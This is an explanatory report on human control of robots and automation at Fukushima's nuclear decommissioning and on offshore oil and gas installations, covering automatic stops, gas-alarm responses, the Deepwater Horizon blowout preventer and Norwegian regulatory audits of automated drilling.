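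Compensation is simpler after a nuclear accident than after one at a gas plant, where victims may have to work out which of several companies to sue. Japan's law on nuclear damage makes the licensee alone liable to victims, with no need to prove fault and no upper limit. The disadvantage is that a robot maker whose faulty brake caused a release would generally owe the victims nothing, so the licensee has to enforce quality through its contracts and its own tests.

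### How much to leave to AI

At KHG, the German emergency service whose robots have no autonomy, the head of operations can intervene in any task. Chiou and colleagues found that emergency services are wary of autonomous functions nobody has thoroughly evaluated. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026) reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium on AI-controlled robots for Fukushima by the end of 2026. The candidates include survey drones and arms that cut up pipes. At the present pace TEPCO could never finish removing the debris, and it hopes to start large-scale removal at Unit 3 in fiscal year 2037.

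The main guidance from regulators is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published together in September 2024. It offers non-binding principles based on the view that established nuclear safety engineering still applies. Under these principles, developers should consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much autonomy it has, and design the human role along with the software.

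The American nuclear regulator's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) sets out a scale of autonomy much like the levels proposed for weapons. It ranges from machines that assist a human decision-maker to machines that decide without human intervention.

At Fukushima, these two considerations would justify giving an AI more freedom in some jobs than in others. An AI that steers a small drone round a pipe could have a good deal of freedom, because the worst likely result is a lost drone. An AI that chooses where to cut with a water jet should have to wait for approval, because nobody can undo the cut. With the arm's fixed programs, engineers can also run a movement on the replica a hundred times and expect the same movement in the reactor, an advantage they would lose with a learned model.

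### Why a reactor shuts itself down

The most important stop in a nuclear plant works without human approval. Sensors track a reactor's power, pressure, temperature and coolant flow. If the readings cross a set limit, the protection system trips the reactor, which ends the chain reaction. Many reactors have four separate sets of sensors and trip when two agree, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip or a power failure cuts off the magnets' current, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds.

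Designers have to show that the plant would stay safe for a while even if the control-room staff did nothing. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's reactor design requirements, REGDOC-2.5.2, set minimum times for cases where safety equipment depends on human action. After a clear indication that action is necessary, staff must have at least 30 minutes to act in the control room, or an hour to act elsewhere in the plant. British practice also uses about 30 minutes. Staff may act sooner, and they can trip the reactor by hand at any time, but designers cannot rely on this earlier action in the safety case.

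The thirty minutes give the staff time to understand what is happening before they act. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed what can go wrong when staff act too soon. The reactor tripped within seconds and the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. The staff cut back the flow within minutes because a misleading water level made them think the system was too full, and about half the core later melted.

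When the earthquake struck Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically. But reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, about 6% of full power at first and still around 1% some hours later. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, which no automatic stop could fix. Over hours and days, with most of their instruments not working, people had to find batteries and decide when to release pressure and whether to pump in seawater. They did not save the reactors, but nobody had designed a machine that could have made those decisions.

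A robot needs the same division of work. If an arm drifts at 20 millimetres a second towards a wall 10 millimetres away, it will hit in half a second, so only an automatic stop can prevent the collision. People should then decide whether to pull the arm back, repair it or cut it off, and the arm must stay still while they decide.

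## Human control in oil and gas work

On an oil or gas platform, a robot can cause an explosion just by being switched on, because a hot motor or a spark can ignite leaking gas. Stopping the robot also does not stop the well. Human control therefore depends on how the robot's stop system works with the platform's.

| Use | What runs by itself | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection robot | The round, including photos and gas readings | The supervisor on shore, and people on board if they have a stop button |
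| Underwater drone | Travel, inspection and docking | The supervisor, but only within range of a link |
| Robotic drill floor | Each sequence of pipe handling | The driller, or a gate that detects people |

### An inspection robot supervised from shore

In a 2025 pilot on Edvard Grieg, a producing platform in the Norwegian North Sea, people in Stavanger scheduled rounds for a Taurob Inspector robot. The robot took photographs, temperatures and gas readings by itself, and the people on shore could also drive it remotely, according to Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development*.

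The oil company Aker BP had earlier tested a four-legged robot, the ANYmal X, on its Valhall platform. *Autonomous Inspection Robot Deployed on Valhall Platform* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2023) reports that the tests included interrupting a mission, taking control from shore and then resuming the inspection. Resuming needs the most care, because someone may have started a job on the route while the robot was stopped.

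In 2026 Aker BP began testing a Taurob robot on Fenris, a new platform that will normally have nobody on board. Aker BP's *Robot inspections at Fenris* explains that people can reach the platform only by gangway from a ship. A robot there is unlikely to hurt anyone, but if it gets stuck on a stairway, it will stay there until a ship arrives. When crew members come aboard, they should be able to disable the robot locally first, so that nobody in Stavanger can start it by mistake.

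### Under water, out of range

Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, uses an underwater drone called Hydrone-R at its Njord field. The drone stays on the seabed and recharges at a docking station. Offshore Technology reports that it once spent 240 days in a row underwater, and that it can travel more than 10 kilometres by itself but only 30 metres when a person steers it.

The difference comes from the communication link. In *Investing in autonomous*, a feature from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, an Equinor manager explains that sound travels about a kilometre under water but carries so little data that he compares it to an old-fashioned text message. Light can carry far more data, but only for about 50 metres.

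Suppose a drone with a single acoustic station at its dock inspects 5 kilometres of pipeline and returns, travelling at 1 metre a second both ways. It is within range for only the first and last kilometres, so nobody can stop it for the other 8 kilometres, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. More stations along the route would close the gap, but the Equinor manager says such a network is costly to build.

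That is acceptable for a drone that only takes pictures. Equinor also wants drones to turn valves. This should need a person's approval here, as it does in a plant, so the drone would have to be within range of a live video link. In June 2026, Equinor began another trial near the Norwegian coast, in which a Sabertooth drone docks and inspects equipment by itself, according to OE Digital's *PXGEO Secures Equinor Deal for Autonomous Subsea Inspection Trials* (2026).

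Equinor hopes to supervise such drones from land instead of from ships. The research institute SINTEF studied this for Havtil in 2025 and found that moving control ashore makes the work depend more on good communications and robust procedures, but does not fundamentally change how people assess the condition of subsea equipment.

### Robots on the drill floor

The drill floor is where a crew joins lengths of pipe and lowers them into the well. It is one of the most dangerous places on a rig because people work beside heavy moving machinery. *Advanced robotics enable revolution on the rig floor* (Whitfield, 2025) describes a land rig in Canada where robot arms guide the pipe. The contractor, Precision Drilling, says it has automated 95% of the floor's activities.

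The driller, who controls the rig from a cabin beside the floor, starts and supervises each robot sequence. At first, drillers ran one sequence at a time and confirmed it before starting the next. Once they knew the machines better, they began to overlap some sequences. This saves time, but the driller has to watch several movements at once and has less time to notice when one is going wrong.

If a person enters the hazard area, a gate system stops all the robots without waiting for the driller. The robots' arms only guide the pipe, while the rig's ordinary hoist lifts it. If the arms stopped and the hoist kept pulling, the pipe could swing or damage an arm, so engineers have to coordinate the arms and the hoist. If an arm breaks down, Precision's crew can still handle pipe by hand.

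The American contractor H&P put a robotic rig to work in Texas in September 2025. It expects to keep the usual crew of five (H&P, 2025). This also means the crew can still take over by hand if the robots fail, at least while it stays in practice. Whitfield reports that the same robotic arms do smaller jobs offshore, such as greasing pipe threads and containing spilled mud.

### Certifying a robot for explosive gas

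Safety rules divide a site into zones by how likely flammable gas is to be present. In Zone 0, an explosive mixture of gas and air is normally present. In Zone 1, it is likely to occur in normal operation, and in Zone 2 it is unlikely and would last only a short time. Equipment must suit its zone. The robot on Edvard Grieg has a Zone 1 rating under ATEX, the EU's rules for explosive atmospheres.

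The US Coast Guard (2011) describes three ways to protect electrical equipment:

- An explosion-proof housing contains any explosion inside it and cools the escaping gases so that they cannot ignite the gas outside.
- Intrinsically safe equipment uses too little energy to ignite gas, even if it sparks.
- A pressurised housing keeps gas out with clean air at a higher pressure than the surroundings.

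Hot surfaces can also ignite gas, so the ANYmal X monitors its own temperature. Equinor uses a version without certification for explosive atmospheres at Northern Lights, a site that handles carbon dioxide, which does not burn.

Certification depends on the equipment staying in good condition. The robot at Northern Lights once fell into a ditch. A similar fall could crack a certified robot's housing or loosen a seal, making the housing useless, so somebody should inspect the robot before it enters a hazardous zone again. Hazardous zones are also only predictions of where gas will be. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, gas probably reached engine rooms that were outside any hazardous zone and contained a lot of unprotected equipment.

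### When the gas alarm sounds

Moving away may be the wrong response to a gas alarm. A robot walking at 0.75 metres a second covers 45 metres in a minute, while a wind of 5 metres a second can carry gas 300 metres in that time, so the robot cannot outrun the cloud and may walk further into it. Gas also burns only at certain concentrations, which the Coast Guard estimates at 5% to 14% for the gas from Deepwater Horizon's well. Close to a large leak, the air may contain too much gas to burn, and a robot leaving that area would have to pass through air where the gas can ignite.

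Switching off a robot during a gas leak can also be the wrong response. Opening an unprotected switch can make a spark. A pressurised housing may lose its protection when its fan stops, while the parts inside are still hot. The battery remains charged, and the control room loses readings that could show where the gas is going. A robot that switches off in a narrow walkway may also block people trying to escape.

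No single command suits every robot, so the duty holder has to choose a response for each one before the alarm.

| Robot | Reasonable response to gas |
|---|---|
| Certified, on a round | Stop clear of the walkway and keep measuring |
| Certified, in an escape route | Move a few metres to a parking place chosen in advance |
| Uncertified, in a normally gas-free area | Switch off when detectors elsewhere raise the alarm, before gas arrives |
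| Arm guiding a pipe | Hold the pipe steady until the driller takes over |

The third response only works if the site's fixed detectors can signal the robot, because the robot is already in the gas by the time its own sensor detects it. Gas alarms often go off at about a fifth of the lowest concentration that burns (1% gas if that limit is 5%), which leaves some margin but not necessarily much time.

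### Connecting the robot to the platform's shutdown

A platform's emergency shutdown system closes valves to isolate the oil and gas. At higher shutdown levels, it also cuts power to equipment that could ignite a leak. But a robot carries its own battery, so cutting the platform's power does not switch it off. The system has to send the robot a separate stop command, usually by radio, and the same shutdown may cut power to the radio mast.

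A robot on an oil and gas site should treat a lost signal as a possible shutdown. The automatic return that makes sense in an ordinary plant could send it through a gas cloud. It would be safer for the robot to stop, check its own gas sensor and move only to the nearest parking place, on a route that the control room has approved for emergencies. A robot can also check an alarm, which spares a worker the danger, but the shutdown shouldn't wait for its report.

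The permit to work must also cover the robot. At Northern Lights, workers had cordoned off the ditch, but nobody had added the cordon to the robot's mission. If the permit office and the robot's supervisor use separate maps, this will happen again, perhaps with a welding job. Closing an area under a permit should automatically close it to the robot.

When the supervisor is on shore, the people on the platform should have priority. They are the ones in danger, and they may hear a leak or see a crane that the robot's camera misses. Anyone on board or on shore should be able to stop the robot, but if someone on the platform stops it, only the platform's control room should be able to release it. An automatic shutdown should override commands from any of these people.

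Human control of robots gets harder when the control room moves from the platform to land. AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land* reports that the Norwegian regulator approved shore control for Ivar Aasen, a platform with about 70 people on board. The manager in charge offshore on such a platform still needs a way to stop a robot without relying on the cable to land.

### How Deepwater Horizon's crew tried to stop the well

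Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that BP had hired from its owner, the contractor Transocean. It had no robots on its drill floor, but it had several ways to stop a blowout, including one meant to work without the crew. On 20 April 2010 these safeguards failed to keep the well shut. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The rig was connected to a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that could close around the drill pipe or cut through it. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) reconstructs the evening from pressure data and a computer simulation.

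| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:51 pm | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 9:09 pm | The flow is strong enough to give clear signs |
| 9:31 pm | The driller notices an odd pressure difference |
| 9:43 pm | The crew closes a first valve, which fails to seal |
| 9:47 pm | The crew closes at least one more, which seals the well |
| 9:49 pm | The first explosion, from gas already above the valves |
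| 9:52–9:56 pm | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button |

The crew took 52 minutes to close the first valve. Earlier that evening they had misread a pressure test as proof that the cement at the bottom of the well was holding, so they had little reason to expect trouble.

The bridge crew received gas alarms, but nobody shut down the engines, even though the engines could have ignited the gas. The detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes raised an alarm but did not trigger a shutdown, and the crew had no training or procedure for when to shut the engines down by hand. The Coast Guard concluded that doing so could have averted an explosion. The decision was not easy, because the rig had no anchors and used its engines to stay above the well. Without them, it could have drifted while still attached.

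The emergency disconnect should have cut the pipe, sealed the well and freed the rig. When the subsea supervisor said he was going to use it, the master told him, "No, calm down." The supervisor pressed the button anyway. The panel seemed to show the right sequence, but the rig had lost its hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel. About five minutes later, the master asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect. The Coast Guard found that the master hadn't known he could order it himself.

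### The automatic stop on the seabed

The blowout preventer also had a "deadman", an automatic system meant to cut the pipe and seal the well if the rig could no longer do so. It triggered only if electrical power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig had all failed, so no amount of gas coming up the pipe would activate it while the rig still had power.

The designers had a good reason to require the loss of all three signals. Cutting the drill pipe is expensive, so they accepted a stop that acts late in exchange for fewer false triggers. Suppose each signal drops out by mistake for one hour in 1,000. A system that reacts to the loss of any one signal would trigger wrongly in about three hours out of every 1,000. If the dropouts are independent, all three coincide for about one hour in a billion.

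Two control units, the blue and yellow pods, could each run the sequence. Wiring faults had probably caused the blue pod to register power and communication as already lost. It then kept checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure until it drained the battery it needed to run the sequence.

A critical valve in the yellow pod had two magnetic coils, either of which could open it. The coils were miswired so that they worked against each other, and the valve would normally have stayed shut with both switched on. But the battery for one coil's computer was probably too weak to work, so the other coil opened the valve alone. By the CSB's account, the two hidden faults cancelled out and the deadman probably did fire.

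It still did not seal the well, because the drill pipe had buckled to one side, out of reach of the blades that should have cut it. The CSB thinks the crew's successful closure at 9:47 caused the buckling by creating a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. The blades then cut only partway through and let the flow resume, so if the CSB is right, the automatic stop reopened a well that the crew had just closed.

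For an earlier investigation, the offshore regulator, now called BSEE, hired the company DNV to examine the blowout preventer. DNV thought the blades had most likely closed two days later, when underwater vehicles triggered another emergency function, though it could not rule out that the deadman had closed them. Later test results available to the CSB showed that DNV's equipment had switched on both coils when the testers meant to switch on one, and one when they meant to switch on both. These results make the CSB's account more convincing but not certain.

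At the time, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the deadman. The crew also had no way to monitor its batteries, although BSEE notes that the technology existed.

### What carries over to robots

A robot's stop control can fail in the same ways. If the master of a rig can be unsure whether he may disconnect it, a worker may well be unsure about stopping a robot that someone onshore is supervising. A spare circuit does not help much if the same technician has miswired it, and a standby battery can run down unnoticed. A test of the stop button also has to check that the robot has responded, because the panel can show the right lights without having sent the command.

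It should take less loss of contact to stop a robot than it took to trigger the rig's deadman system. A robot that stops by mistake usually loses a few minutes, so any missing signal can be enough reason to stop. An underwater drone partway through turning a valve is closer to the rig's situation, because stopping then may be worse than finishing.

Much else about oil and gas work doesn't carry over to robots. A well under pressure keeps flowing after the machinery on the rig stops, while a robot on a level floor stays where it is. Staff can test a robot's stop function every morning, but they can hardly cut through a drill pipe every week as a test. BSEE describes tests from 2004 in which 7.5% of attempts to cut pipe failed at the highest closing pressure used.

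### The duty holder's responsibility

Offshore safety law makes the duty holder responsible for the whole installation, including equipment that another company supplies. Aker Solutions provided the robot on Edvard Grieg as a service, but Aker BP still has to make sure it is safe.

In Britain, the Safety Case Regulations of 2015 require the duty holder to prepare a safety case that identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident and shows how they are controlled. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation operates, and any revision before a material change. An independent person must also verify safety-critical equipment. A camera robot on a quiet deck may not need a revised safety case, but a robot that turns valves or connects to the emergency shutdown system probably does.

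Norwegian law likewise requires the duty holder to check that its contractors follow the rules. In 2014 the CSB criticised the main American regulation for not requiring companies to identify and manage every safety-critical element. A company can comply with such a regulation even if nobody has tested its deadman.

### What Norwegian inspectors found on an automated rig

In October 2021, inspectors spent five days on the drilling rig Transocean Enabler, which was using automated drilling for Equinor. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil) lists six breaches of the regulations in its *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021). One breach was by Equinor, which had required the automation in its contract but had not checked whether Transocean was managing the risks.

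The other five concerned Transocean. Some workers told the inspectors that the threshold for taking manual control was high, and most did not know the risks of switching between automatic and manual. Drillers commonly stayed in the chair for three to six hours, and sometimes for a whole shift. Temporary staff did not have to show that they knew the system. The company also timed the crew's work, with one set of 28 indicators measuring individual tasks in minutes and seconds.

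Equinor's contract measured Transocean partly by speed and by how efficiently it used the automation. These indicators are probably the most worrying finding for anyone who wants drillers to intervene, because switching to manual control takes time and a crew whose every task appears on a scoreboard has a reason to wait a little longer.

Software updates were also a problem. Engineers had made about 300 updates and fixes since installing the system, and had mostly assessed the risk within the software, not to the drilling operation. An update that works correctly can still surprise a driller if it changes when the machine hands back control.

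The regulator has since found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Havtil's *Report on alarm management systems in drillers cabins* describes several companies with high alarm rates and many alarms that stay on permanently, which makes a new one easy to miss. Several had not properly analysed the driller's workload. Deepwater Horizon's crew had set some detectors not to sound so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

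Stopping a drilling operation abruptly can be dangerous, since switching off the pumps lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well and may let gas in. Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* describes research at the Norwegian institute NORCE on a system that moves drilling into a temporary safe state when something unexpected happens, so that the driller has time to understand the problem before taking over. This is much better than handing a failing operation to someone who has been sitting for five hours, but it works only if the designers have found a state that is safe in that particular well.

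*Automation and autonomous systems*, a study for the regulator by Johnsen, Holen and colleagues, found that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users. Aker BP's trial on Fenris fits that pattern, since it began before the platform started producing, while the risks were still small. But a platform with no oil or gas cannot have a real leak, so before production begins, planned for the third quarter of 2027, Aker BP should also send the robot simulated gas alarms and shutdown orders, and cut the robot's link during some of them.
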